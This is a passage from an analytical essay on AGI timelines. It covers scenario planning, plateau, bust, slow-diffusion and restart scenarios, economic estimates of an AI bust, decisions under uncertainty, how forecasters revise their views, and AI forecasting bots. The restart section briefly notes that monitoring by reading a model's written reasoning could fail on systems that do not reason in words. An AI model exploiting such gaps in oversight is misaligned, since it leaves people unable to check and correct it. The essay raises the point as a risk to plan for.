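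His team applied this to oil. Some exporting countries were already earning more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to pump more, while importers needed more every year. A sharp price rise was therefore likely, although nobody could say when. Prices roughly quadrupled in the months after October 1973, and Shell's managers had already thought about such a world. This is the method's most famous success, but one success is little evidence of how often scenario planning helps.

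The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a more formal version for its AI scenarios, which it finished in April 2025:

1. **List the drivers.** The team chose 25 parameters that could change a major decision, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research threefold.
2. **Keep the ones that vary separately.** Nine remained. For example, the team dropped a shortage of training data because it matters mainly through its effect on automated research.
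3. **Combine them.** If each of the nine either happens or doesn't, there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations.
4. **Remove combinations that are inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant.** Ruling out one combination of two parameters removes a quarter of the total, or 128.
5. **Group the rest and write the stories.** The team reduced them to about ten, wrote each one year by year and revised them with comments from 20 outside experts.

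The fourth step relies heavily on judgment. The team ruled out a scenario in which the United States and China escalate an AI rivalry without automated AI research, because it thought governments wouldn't make AI a security priority without the rapid gains from such automation. That assumption is questionable if scaling fails, since two armies could still compete for years to make better use of existing AI. The team also left out a scenario it considered plausible, in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, because misuse mattered more to policymakers.

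The Centre considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it, so the share that end badly does not indicate how probable a bad outcome is. The US Federal Reserve is also preparing for a range of AI outcomes, from a growth boom to attacks on critical infrastructure, according to *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026).

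### Why a convincing story may be unlikely

Adding details to a scenario makes it easier to believe but less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, even though the combined event can't happen without the suspension.

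If a scenario has five steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a 33% chance. Adding five more details, each 90% likely given everything before it, lowers that to 19%. Planners should therefore assign probabilities to broad events, such as "the best capability scores barely rise for three years", and use detailed scenarios only to think through the consequences.

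The four scenarios below start in December 2026 and run to about 2031. Their dates and events are invented.

### What existing models could still do

Wack would have counted existing AI as already determined. If progress stopped tomorrow, companies could keep running the models they have, and nobody could recall the ones people have downloaded. Today's models can solve open problems in mathematics and write most of the code at leading AI companies, though they are less reliable in everyday company work than on tests.

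Users would also keep getting more out of existing models. Most organizations have barely begun to redesign their work around AI, and better agent software can improve a model's results without new training. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of at least nine each year. Part of that fall comes from training smaller models to match larger ones, so the cost would probably fall more slowly if research stalled.

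Existing problems would also remain. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England says AI has made cyberattacks and operational failures a more prominent threat to finance, and points to recent incidents in which developers had trouble controlling agents. Criminals could keep using today's models while companies fixed the weaknesses those models had found. Models would also go out of date as laws, software and prices changed, so developers would have to pay for some retraining to keep them useful.

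### Plateau: larger models stop getting better

In 2027 two leading companies finish training runs with several times the compute of their previous ones. Customers can hardly tell the new models from the old. Reinforcement learning still raises scores on problems with checkable answers, but the models remain poor at choosing research projects, and training them on grades from other models mostly teaches them to get high grades rather than to choose well.

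The companies blame mistakes in those particular runs and try again in 2028. When the next models also disappoint, they cancel the larger runs planned for 2029 and use the computing power to serve customers. Rivals catch up because the leaders have stopped advancing, and prices fall. By 2031 AI is a large, competitive business with thin profits, and most of its engineers work on reliability and cost. In *A Bright Winter*, a similar scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, a large training run in 2027 brings limited returns and nobody trains a new large-scale model in 2028.

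AI would still be very useful. Programmers and mathematicians would keep their tools at lower prices, and companies could build on a model without worrying that a new one would replace it in four months. Investors who had paid for rapid growth would lose money. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) describes how disappointment about AI's effect on productivity could spread, as companies cut investment, unused equipment goes out of date and households with less stock market wealth spend less. A plateau would therefore probably lead to a financial bust.

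Safety researchers would have more time to find out which of their methods work, because they could study one generation of models for years. But there might be fewer of them, because donors and governments lose interest in a danger that seems to have receded. Lawmakers would turn from future catastrophes to fraud, liability and jobs. Rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute would be easier to keep up to date, since the largest training runs would no longer be growing.

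The earliest sign that scaling had stopped working would be two much larger pretraining runs that don't lower loss on newly written text. Other signs would be companies advertising new models mainly on price and speed, and a shrinking gap between the leaders and their imitators. The evidence in December 2026 is mostly against a plateau, because pretraining loss fell quickly during the year and capability scores kept rising. The best evidence for a plateau is METR's finding that models couldn't design a useful AI evaluation.

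### Bust: the money runs out while the methods still work

In 2028 a company that rents out AI chips fails to refinance its debt. Lenders look again at similar borrowers and find that many depend on the same few customers. Data center projects stop halfway, one leading AI company sells itself to a cloud provider, and AI companies postpone the largest training runs planned for 2029 for lack of money. Yet each new model is still about as good as expected from the scaling trend.

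Funding could well run short. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* cites a JPMorgan projection that data centers will need about $700 billion in 2026, which cash flow and high-grade bonds can probably cover. The projected need rises to more than $1.4 trillion by 2030, which exceeds what those sources can currently supply.

Circular deals could spread the losses. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 such deals. AI firms promised their backers $1.4 trillion of future revenue in return for about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt. If one of those firms fails, the company that funded it can lose both its investment and an expected customer. *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports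 that large US banks are exposed to technology firms, data center developers and the vehicles and utilities that finance them. The Bank of England calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

Early signs of this scenario appeared in autumn 2026. *After the Bubble Bursts* (Krugman, 2026) reports that by November 8, shares in the largest cloud companies had fallen 27% from their peak and insurance against default on AI companies' bonds had become much more expensive. But investors might just be getting more selective. *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (Mathis, 2026) describes a soft landing in which investors drop the weakest business models and keep funding the rest. Failed bond sales for data centers that already have a committed tenant would be a more serious sign, especially if chip rental prices were falling and new models were still improving.

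### What a bust would cost the US economy

In November the *Wall Street Journal* reported that an AI bust would be "a painful hit" but that economists disagreed about how painful. Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026) quotes the report, which adds that many economists think even a gradual deflation could cripple growth.

Published estimates assume very different shocks. The economist Jason Furman ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model for *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, calculated only the effect of lower share prices on consumer spending. So did *The Economist*, in an article that The Nightly reprinted as *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand*. Fortune (2025) reported a forecast by the consultancy Oxford Economics for a downturn across the technology sector. The most severe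 figures come from the Federal Reserve (2026), which tests each year whether large banks could survive a deep recession.

| Estimate | Assumed shock | Effect on the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Furman | The data center boom ends and AI share gains disappear | Growth about 0.5 points lower in the first year and 0.25 in the second |
| Bivens | Share values fall by $10 trillion | Consumer spending lower by 0.65% of GDP |
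| The Nightly | Shares fall as far as in the dot-com crash | Consumer spending lower by 1.6% of GDP |
| Fortune | Technology downturn | Growth below 1% in 2026 |
| Federal Reserve | Severe global recession, with shares down 58% | GDP down 4.6% from its peak, unemployment at 10% |

Furman's estimate is low mainly because the United States imports most of the equipment. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their computers was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that was imports, which don't count towards GDP. In the model, the construction boom had raised GDP by only 0.3%, and the rise in share prices brought the total to 0.6%. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) puts the IMF's forecast for US growth in 2027 at 2.3%, so growth would still be about 1.8% in Furman's bust.

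In the model, a bust is roughly a boom in reverse, but faster. Furman warns that this is just one model. A real crash can do damage that has no counterpart in the boom, for example if bankruptcies make banks afraid to lend to anyone.

The estimates based on share prices depend on how much people cut their spending for each dollar of stock market wealth they lose. Bivens uses two cents. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites research that puts it at about 2.7 cents, and considers a $3 trillion fall in share values, which would cut spending by about $81 billion, or 0.24% of GDP. At that rate, share values would have to fall by about $20 trillion to reach the 1.6% in *The Economist*'s estimate. Mitra and Rapach's paper for the Atlanta Fed, *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (2026), also projects substantial falls in consumption if the S&P 500 drops by 25%, 35% or 50%.

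A recession is not necessarily the most likely result of a bust. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that Capital Economics expects slower U.S. growth rather than a recession as long as customers keep paying for AI services, with more of the damage in Taiwan and South Korea, which supply the equipment. However, Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) found that macroeconomists considered a collapse in AI spending the likely cause of the next recession. They most often expected that recession to start in 2029 or later.

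The Federal Reserve's figures are a useful example of how bad things could get if an AI crash set off a general financial crisis, but they are not an estimate of an AI bust. *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications* describes an imagined recession that begins with an abrupt fall in investors' appetite for risk, whatever the cause. The 2025 test had a smaller fall in share prices (50%) but a larger fall in GDP (7.8%), so the numbers partly reflect the designers' choices.

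The Bank of England is testing AI shocks more directly. 信報財經新聞's *英國央行將對私人市場開展壓力測試* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, describes an exercise in which 46 institutions must say how they would respond to a five-year global downturn. The scenario includes interest rates of 7%, a 35% fall in British shares and several AI-related shocks. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that in October the Bank was also considering a separate test of AI's effect on the financial sector.

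### After the bust

By 2029, computing power is cheap. The surviving AI companies rent data centers from their new owners at a fraction of the original cost, and universities can afford experiments that only the largest companies could run before. Progress picks up again in 2030, after a delay of perhaps one or two years.

Workers might be worse off in this scenario than in a boom. *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (Rosalsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that past recessions accelerated automation. A company that has to cut costs has a stronger reason to reorganize around software it already owns. Here that software is very capable, so AI could cause more unemployment after its investors lose their money than it did before.

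A bust would also hurt safety research. AI companies short of cash would probably cut work that brings in no revenue, and donors with much of their wealth in AI shares would have less to give. Independent researchers would gain from cheap compute, but they would still need salaries. Governments would be busy with banks and unemployment. But a government that rescued an AI company could demand safety tests and access to its models in return, which would give it more influence than it has today.

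### Slow diffusion: AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is important but will change the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They say that inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organizations to use those products well are separate stages, each with its own speed limit.

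Electric motors show why the last stage takes so long. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they redesigned the whole factory around many small motors, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool was widely used, but it missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it.

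In this scenario, scaling keeps improving AI but has much less effect than its supporters expect. In 2027 an insurer's AI agent wrongly rejects thousands of claims, and courts hold the insurer responsible. Other insurers then refuse to cover decisions that no person has approved. By 2029 most regulated industries require a named employee to sign off on AI's work, so output can grow only as fast as people can check it. By 2031 AI beats experts on nearly every test, but most hospitals, courts and government offices look much as they did in 2026.

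AI could raise output substantially even if it spreads slowly. If AI triples the speed of tasks that take up 30% of working time, the same work takes 80% as long (70% + 10%), so output per hour rises by 25%. If organizations that make up 4% of the economy reorganize to use AI each year, it adds about one percentage point to annual growth for 25 years. That would be a large boom by historical standards, but far below the 30% annual growth that some economists use to define transformative AI.

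AI companies would respond by selling finished services, such as completed tax returns, and accepting the legal risk. Their revenue would grow more slowly than their models' abilities, which could make it hard to repay their debts. The agencies that already oversee medicine, transport and finance would lead the development of regulation, industry by industry. Safety researchers would learn from many small failures in ordinary use before AI ran anything critical. Narayanan and Kapoor favor this gradual learning and want governments to make society more resilient rather than try to keep AI in a few hands.

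The argument for slow diffusion is weakest for AI research. An AI company doesn't need a hospital's approval to let its models run experiments, and it can reorganize its own staff in weeks. Even if diffusion is slow elsewhere, the models inside these companies could be far ahead of anything the public sees in use. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that research also has to wait for experiments and real-world feedback. That may be true, but METR's estimate for Anthropic is some evidence that the wait is getting shorter.

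This scenario already fits the wider economy of late 2026 quite well, since AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment. It would look more likely if benchmark scores kept rising while the share of AI's work that needs human approval stayed the same. Rapid adoption in a cautious field such as hospital medicine would be evidence against it.

### Restart: a stall, then a different method

This scenario begins like the plateau scenario. Larger models fall short of expectations in 2027 and 2028, investors leave, and by 2029 most people regard early AGI as another failed prediction. AI companies close their safety teams and governments let temporary rules expire. Then, in 2030, a small group finds a way for AI to learn good judgment from a few examples, as people do.

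What happens next depends on spare compute, which AI safety researchers call an overhang. In 2030 the data centers needed to use the method at full scale already exist, and many are cheap to rent, whereas in 2026 companies would have had to build them. If the first successful experiment uses a thousandth of the computing power available for a single training run, companies with access to idle chips could scale up the method a thousandfold in months. At the recent pace of growth in training compute, that would take more than four years. Capability could therefore rise by several years' worth of normal progress before anyone has adjusted.

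AI progress has restarted before on a smaller scale. Progress in pretraining at OpenAI had nearly stalled when the company released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and AI progress sped up again. But other new methods took much longer to produce results. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. A new method usually starts out worse than a mature one, and chips built for today's models may not suit it. Owners might also have scrapped or sold their idle hardware before the new method arrives. A restart over several years is therefore at least as plausible as a sudden one.

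Today's models could shorten the search for a replacement for scaling. Even if they never improved, they could write code and run thousands of small experiments, giving researchers far more help than their predecessors had in the 1970s or 1990s.

A sudden restart would be the most dangerous of the four scenarios. Methods for monitoring current models, such as reading the reasoning they write down, might not work on a system that doesn't reason in words. People experienced in controlling advanced AI would have moved to other jobs. Rules that apply only above a threshold of training compute could miss new systems that needed less. Today's leading AI companies would have no guaranteed advantage, since anyone with the idea and enough money could rent the hardware.

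The economy would go from a slump to a boom, and people would have little time to prepare for job losses they had stopped expecting.

The signs would be hard to see, particularly if the inventors kept the method secret. Outsiders might notice someone renting unusual amounts of idle compute, or well-known researchers leaving for the same small company. If the results were public, the most important sign would be a steeper scaling curve. In the illustrative scaling law with an exponent of 0.1, halving the distance to the lowest possible loss took 1,024 times as much compute, but with an exponent of 0.2 it would take 32 times as much. Such a method could perform badly in small experiments and still overtake all other methods once scaled up.

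### Telling a stall from a deliberate slowdown

AI progress could also slow because people decide to slow it. The Centre for Future Generations separates this case from a plateau. In its Plateau scenarios, companies stop training larger models or suffer setbacks such as cyberattacks. In its Diplomacy scenarios, a major AI incident in late 2027 leads to a slowdown while AI is still improving well. One of these ends in careful, licensed progress, while in the other, *Unstable Pause*, competition restarts the race.

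If scaling stalls for technical reasons, nobody gains much by training a larger model, so there is no need to stop anyone from doing it. In a deliberate slowdown, the next model would still be better, and any company or country that broke the agreement could get ahead. Governments would therefore have to inspect data centers for as long as the agreement lasted. If the agreement collapsed, progress could resume very quickly because developers would already know how to build better models.

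Companies may misrepresent which of the two is happening. One with a disappointing new model might prefer to announce that it is delaying the release out of caution. Several observations together can help outsiders check:

| Observation | Plateau, or a restart before the new method | Bust | Slow diffusion | Deliberate slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement from ten times more compute | Much smaller than the trend predicts | On trend | On trend | On trend in any runs that continue |
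| Largest training runs | Shrink after poor results | Shrink after lenders withdraw | Keep growing | Shrink after a law or agreement |
| Price of renting AI chips | Falls gradually | Falls sharply | Holds up if use keeps growing | Depends on whether the limits cover use as well as training |
| Use of existing models | Grows as prices fall | Grows where it cuts costs | Grows slowly in regulated work | Grows unless the limits cover it |

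The first row is the most informative, but only AI companies have the data. A regulator could ask them to report the loss, compute and date of every large training run, including runs they abandoned. The dates matter because a plateau and a bust can cause each other. If poor results came before the funding cuts, the methods had probably stopped working, but if the cuts came first, progress may have stalled only for lack of money.

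## Acting on the forecast and revising it

In the worked distribution, the sceptic put the chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist by the end of 2028 at 8%, and the believer put it at 73%. They may never agree on the date, but they can check whether they need different plans.

### Three plans and three futures

Suppose an organization has three options. It can act as if AGI is near and spend nearly all its money by the end of 2028, act as if AGI is distant and spread the money over 20 years, or commit in stages. If it commits in stages, it starts now on work that is cheap or takes a long time to arrange, and decides on the rest when it sees signposts it chose in advance.

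The table shows the loss from each plan in three futures, on a scale from 0 (the best possible result) to 100 (the worst). "Short timelines" means a superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2028. In a plateau, making models larger stops improving them, and in a bust, funding runs out. All the losses are illustrative.

| Plan | Short timelines | Plateau | Bust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act as if AGI is near | 20 | 50 | 60 |
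| Act as if AGI is distant | 100 | 5 | 25 |
| Commit in stages | 45 | 15 | 20 |

Acting as if AGI is near does worst in a bust, because the organization has spent its reserves just as its income falls. Committing in stages does worse than acting early if timelines are short, because some decisions come late.

One way to choose is by expected loss, the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. The next table uses the three forecasts from the worked distribution and splits the remaining probability evenly between the two stalls.

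| Plan | Sceptic (8%) | Central (35%) | Believer (73%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act as if AGI is near | 52 | 43 | **29** |
| Act as if AGI is distant | 22 | 45 | 77 |
| Commit in stages | **20** | **27** | 38 |

The organization should act as if AGI is distant if the chance of short timelines is below about 4%, act as if it is near if the chance is above 60%, and commit in stages if the chance is in between. The sceptic and the central forecaster should therefore choose the same plan, even though their estimates of that chance differ by more than a factor of four.

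Another way to choose is to pick the plan with the smallest maximum regret. A plan's regret in a given future is how much more it loses than the best plan for that future. Acting as if AGI is near has a regret of 0 with short timelines, 45 in a plateau and 40 in a bust, so its maximum is 45. The maximum is 80 for acting as if AGI is distant and 25 for committing in stages, so committing in stages is again the best choice.

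Choosing the option with the least maximum regret doesn't require probabilities, which helps when people can't agree on them. But it also means that new evidence about when AGI will arrive can't change the choice. Even if it were 99% sure of short timelines, an organization using this rule would still commit in stages, which would be a mistake.

The result depends heavily on when the later stages come. If they came so late that staging lost 70 with short timelines instead of 45, its maximum regret would be 50, and acting as if AGI is near would have the lowest. Acting as if AGI is near would also have the lowest expected loss once the probability of short timelines passed 43%, instead of 60%. So an organization that can't make decisions quickly has a much weaker case for waiting.

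The table also leaves out steady progress towards AGI in the 2030s, which the central forecaster considers quite likely. A real analysis should include it as a fourth future.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND developed a method for decisions like this, called robust decision making, and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). The usual approach is to agree on a forecast and then find the best plan for it. Robust decision making starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails:

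1. List the possible plans, the uncertainties, and the results that matter.
2. Use a computer model to run each plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertainties.
3. Find out what the combinations in which a plan does badly have in common.
4. Change the plan to deal with those conditions, and run it again.
5. Compare what the surviving plans cost and what they protect against.

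Decision-makers consider probabilities only at the end, when they ask whether the conditions that would make a plan fail are likely enough to worry about. RAND researchers used the method with a water agency in Southern California and found that its long-term plan was most vulnerable to a combination of a drier climate, scarcer imported water and less rain soaking into the ground. The agency could start watching for those conditions without agreeing on a climate forecast.

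The same search can also be run on the small table above, assuming that every stall is a plateau or that every stall is a bust, instead of an even split. The threshold at which acting as if AGI is near becomes best barely changes, from 58% to 62%. But acting as if AGI is distant is best up to 15% if every stall is a plateau, and never best if every stall is a bust. So the sceptic needs to know which kind of stall to expect, but the central forecaster doesn't.

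The method can only test futures that somebody has put into the model. For AGI, no model of the economy or AI research is reliable enough to take literally, so the list of conditions under which a plan fails is more useful than the scores.

### A government and a funder

Mowshowitz writes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it fails when the crucial events take longer. Patel says that Erdil and Kokotajlo, whose forecasts are very different, similarly agreed in their debate that the world needs a sensible plan whichever of their probabilities is used.

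Three measures are useful to a government in every case. It can require companies to report every large training run, which would show an acceleration early and help to tell a plateau from a bust. It can improve its cyber defenses, because criminals can already use today's models. And it can hire people who can test AI systems, so it doesn't have to rely on what companies choose to publish.

Other measures pay off in only one of the three futures:

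| Future | Government | Funder of safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | A draft agreement to pause, with inspectors ready to enter data centers | Computing power reserved at today's prices |
| Plateau | A ten-year program to retrain workers for jobs alongside AI that changes little | Doctoral scholarships that take five years to produce researchers |
| Bust | A legal procedure for taking over a failed AI company's models | A cash reserve to hire researchers whom AI companies lay off |

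A government should start drafting an agreement and training inspectors before it has proof of short timelines. This work can take years, so a government that waits for proof would probably start too late, and preparing unnecessarily is much less harmful than needing an agreement and inspectors and not having them. The retraining program is expensive and loses little from a two-year delay, so the government can wait for a signpost before starting it.

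A funder with $100 million for safety research would spend all of it by the end of 2028 if it acted as if AGI were near, or $5 million a year if it acted as if AGI were distant. It might instead spend $25 million a year for two years and then decide what to do with the other half. Whichever forecast proves right, the first half is well spent on researchers who can move between topics and on tests that work on many kinds of model.

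The funder could invest the second half in AI shares, which might soar as AGI approached, when the money would be most useful. But they would collapse in a bust, when other donors have less to give. A funder whose donors already own a lot of AI shares should probably keep its reserve in something else.

### How much a forecast should move

An organization that commits in stages has to keep revising its forecast, and the revisions can be bad even if each one seems reasonable. As in the example of the optimistic executive, the possible changes should average to zero.

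Even so, rises and falls need not be equally common. The forecaster with a 10% chance of AGI in 2027 and a median in 2032 gives AGI a 54% chance of arriving by the end of 2032. If 2027 passes without AGI and she learns nothing else, that chance falls to 44/90 = 49%, and her median moves to 2033. She had a 90% chance of making this small cut and a 10% chance of rising to 100%, which average out to 54%. A median that moves slightly later in most years is therefore not a sign of bias.

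*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test for whether someone changes their mind too much. The test uses only the series of probabilities they gave for one yes-or-no event, so nobody has to judge what the evidence meant. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability. Uncertainty at probability p is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. For a forecaster who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

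An example with two coin tosses shows why. Suppose someone forecasts the chance of getting two heads, starting at 25%. If the first toss is tails, her forecast drops to 0% and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, her forecast rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty (0.25 × 0.75).

Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by some deadline goes from 50% to 35%, then 55%, then 80%:

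| Change | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 35% | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| 35% to 55% | 0.0400 | −0.0200 | 0.0600 |
| 55% to 80% | 0.0625 | 0.0875 | −0.0250 |
| **Total** | **0.1250** | **0.0900** | **0.0350** |

For a single change from p to q, the difference is (2p − 1)(p − q). Its expected value is zero because the expected value of q is p. The difference is positive when a forecast moves back towards 50% and negative when it moves further away. Too much movement therefore means someone keeps becoming confident and then losing that confidence.

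This forecaster's movement was 39% larger than the fall in her uncertainty, but one series like hers proves almost nothing. For a rational forecaster, the two quantities are equal only on average, and one who starts at 50% has an expected movement of 0.25 by the time she learns the answer, twice the 0.125 in this series so far. Augenblick and Rabin's simplest proof requires a movement above 5 to reject rational updating with 95% confidence from a single series starting at 50%. A harder proof lowers that to 2.07, and their simulations suggest the true cutoff is about 1.31, still more than ten times this forecaster's movement. For tests on many series together, they recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 24 series like this one.

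With enough data, the test finds errors. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% too much movement in their forecasts on average. People who revised their forecasts a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) report in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. New benchmark scores give AI forecasters a steady supply of weak evidence.

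### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has published more of its changes of mind than almost any other forecasting group. The table shows median forecasts for when AGI will arrive from its two best-known members, who define AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 dates are approximate.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
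|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Errors in their model, evidence that AI had slowed programmers down, no large jump in abilities |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in *AI 2027*, early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model, adjusted by judgment |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons, better coding agents |
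| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 (whole group) | | METR's report on Anthropic |

Forecasters who moved their AGI timelines later in 2025 were mostly following evidence, even though AI progress was speeding up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) explains that very fast progress had seemed plausible, perhaps with a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. Instead, horizons were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 historically, and there was no large jump. Kokotajlo broadly agreed with Greenblatt and moved his median to the end of 2029. Forecasters can reasonably move a forecast later when progress speeds up if they had given some weight to even faster progress.

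The April 2026 forecast changed for mixed reasons. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites newly tested models and a shorter doubling time, both based on measurements. But Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his doubling time of four months. His median for automated coding moved by about a year and a half, so roughly a third of the change came from lowering the requirement. He may have been right to lower it, but nobody can check that decision against data.

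In August, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three methods, all using inputs he had chosen, gave him nearly the same date. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, although Lifland had seen the output of one simple model beforehand.

The November revision clearly followed new evidence, but most of it came from one report with wide uncertainty. If METR later lowers its estimate towards 1.3, the group should move its dates later again by a similar amount.

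Lifland's longer record looks more like predictable drift. Between 2021 and April 2025, his median went from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. If moves in either direction were equally likely, all five would go the same way one time in 16, so this is weak evidence. But he explains that in 2021 he was discounting short timelines because people who work on AI safety are selected for believing in them. He seems to have discounted them too much and then spent several years correcting that.

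Augenblick and Rabin's test doesn't work on this table. They prove that a rational forecaster could produce any series of expected values, because the size of a reasonable change depends on how wide the underlying distribution is. Medians have the same problem. The group also decided in August 2026 that its forecasts would assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Some members had already assumed this and others had not thought much about it, so part of any change in the forecasts since then could come from the change in definition.

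### Patel's change of mind

Patel, who had been arguing the opposing view, made a larger revision in November 2026 than any Kokotajlo made that year. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel recalls arguing for a year and a half that AI's poor ability to learn on the job limits its usefulness.

Some of the evidence in Patel's essay was new. Besides METR's report, it cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 worth over the summer. Both figures measure how much companies use AI, which can rise much faster than the benefit they get from it.

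The essay relies more on an argument about mathematics. Patel accepts that AI is much better at settling well-defined problems than at finding new theories, but thinks AI research mostly needs the first skill. A mathematician wants to understand why a result holds, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter. Persistent trial and error is therefore worth more in AI research than in mathematics.

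Anyone reasoning from mathematics to other work needs an argument like this, and this one is fairly good. Its weak point is the computing power that checking can require. A computer can check a proof with very little, but finding out whether a training method works at full scale may take a large share of a company's chips. The argument also supports only the first of Patel's two new forecasts, that AI will soon match the best AI researchers. It gives much less reason to expect AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

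The direction of Patel's change of view seems justified. Patel describes a change over three months, and much of the evidence dates from August and September. Still, the essay came out eight days after METR's report and three days after the AI Futures Project's revision, which looks like following the mood. Nobody can judge the size of the change, because "at least the better part of a decade" was not a probability.

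A few habits would make revisions like these easier to judge:

1. Publish the probability of one fixed event at every update, such as AGI by the end of 2030, as well as the median.
2. Record separately how much of each change came from new data, from new arguments, from corrected mistakes, and from time passing.
3. Make some predictions for the next 12 months. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Both will have something to explain if they are wrong.

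### What AI forecasting systems can add

AI systems could do much of this work cheaply, since they can answer the same hundred questions every week. On ordinary questions, they are now about as good as the best human forecasters. Metaculus runs tournaments that compare a team of its ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Spring Results* put the lead at 1.25 points in spring 2026, with a 95% interval that ran from a professional lead of 4.87 to a bot lead of 2.37. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a lead of 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance.

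Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer, ahead of every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding more AI forecasters can make the combined forecast worse.

Other tests have given broadly similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports one from the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of the questions can be answered from databases, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and that the best systems may partly be restating prediction market prices. An organization planning for AGI has no such database or reliable market to consult.

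Its most important questions are also conditional, such as how much the risk of a disaster would fall if the government limited training runs. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Nobody has published a good measure of how they do now, although the institute is working on one. Experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters.

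Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Governments are more likely to limit AI after an accident, so accidents may be more common in futures with limits, even if the limits prevent some. To test whether AI systems can tell causation from correlation, the institute has them forecast outcomes in the strategy game *Freeciv*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

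Like people, AI systems also misjudge progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, shortly before it seems to have solved one. For now, an organization committing in stages would do better to ask these systems about its signposts than about the date of AGI. For example, it could ask whether OpenAI's compute spending will grow by half next year. The systems have already shown they can forecast similar questions, and the organization will learn within a year whether the answer was any good.
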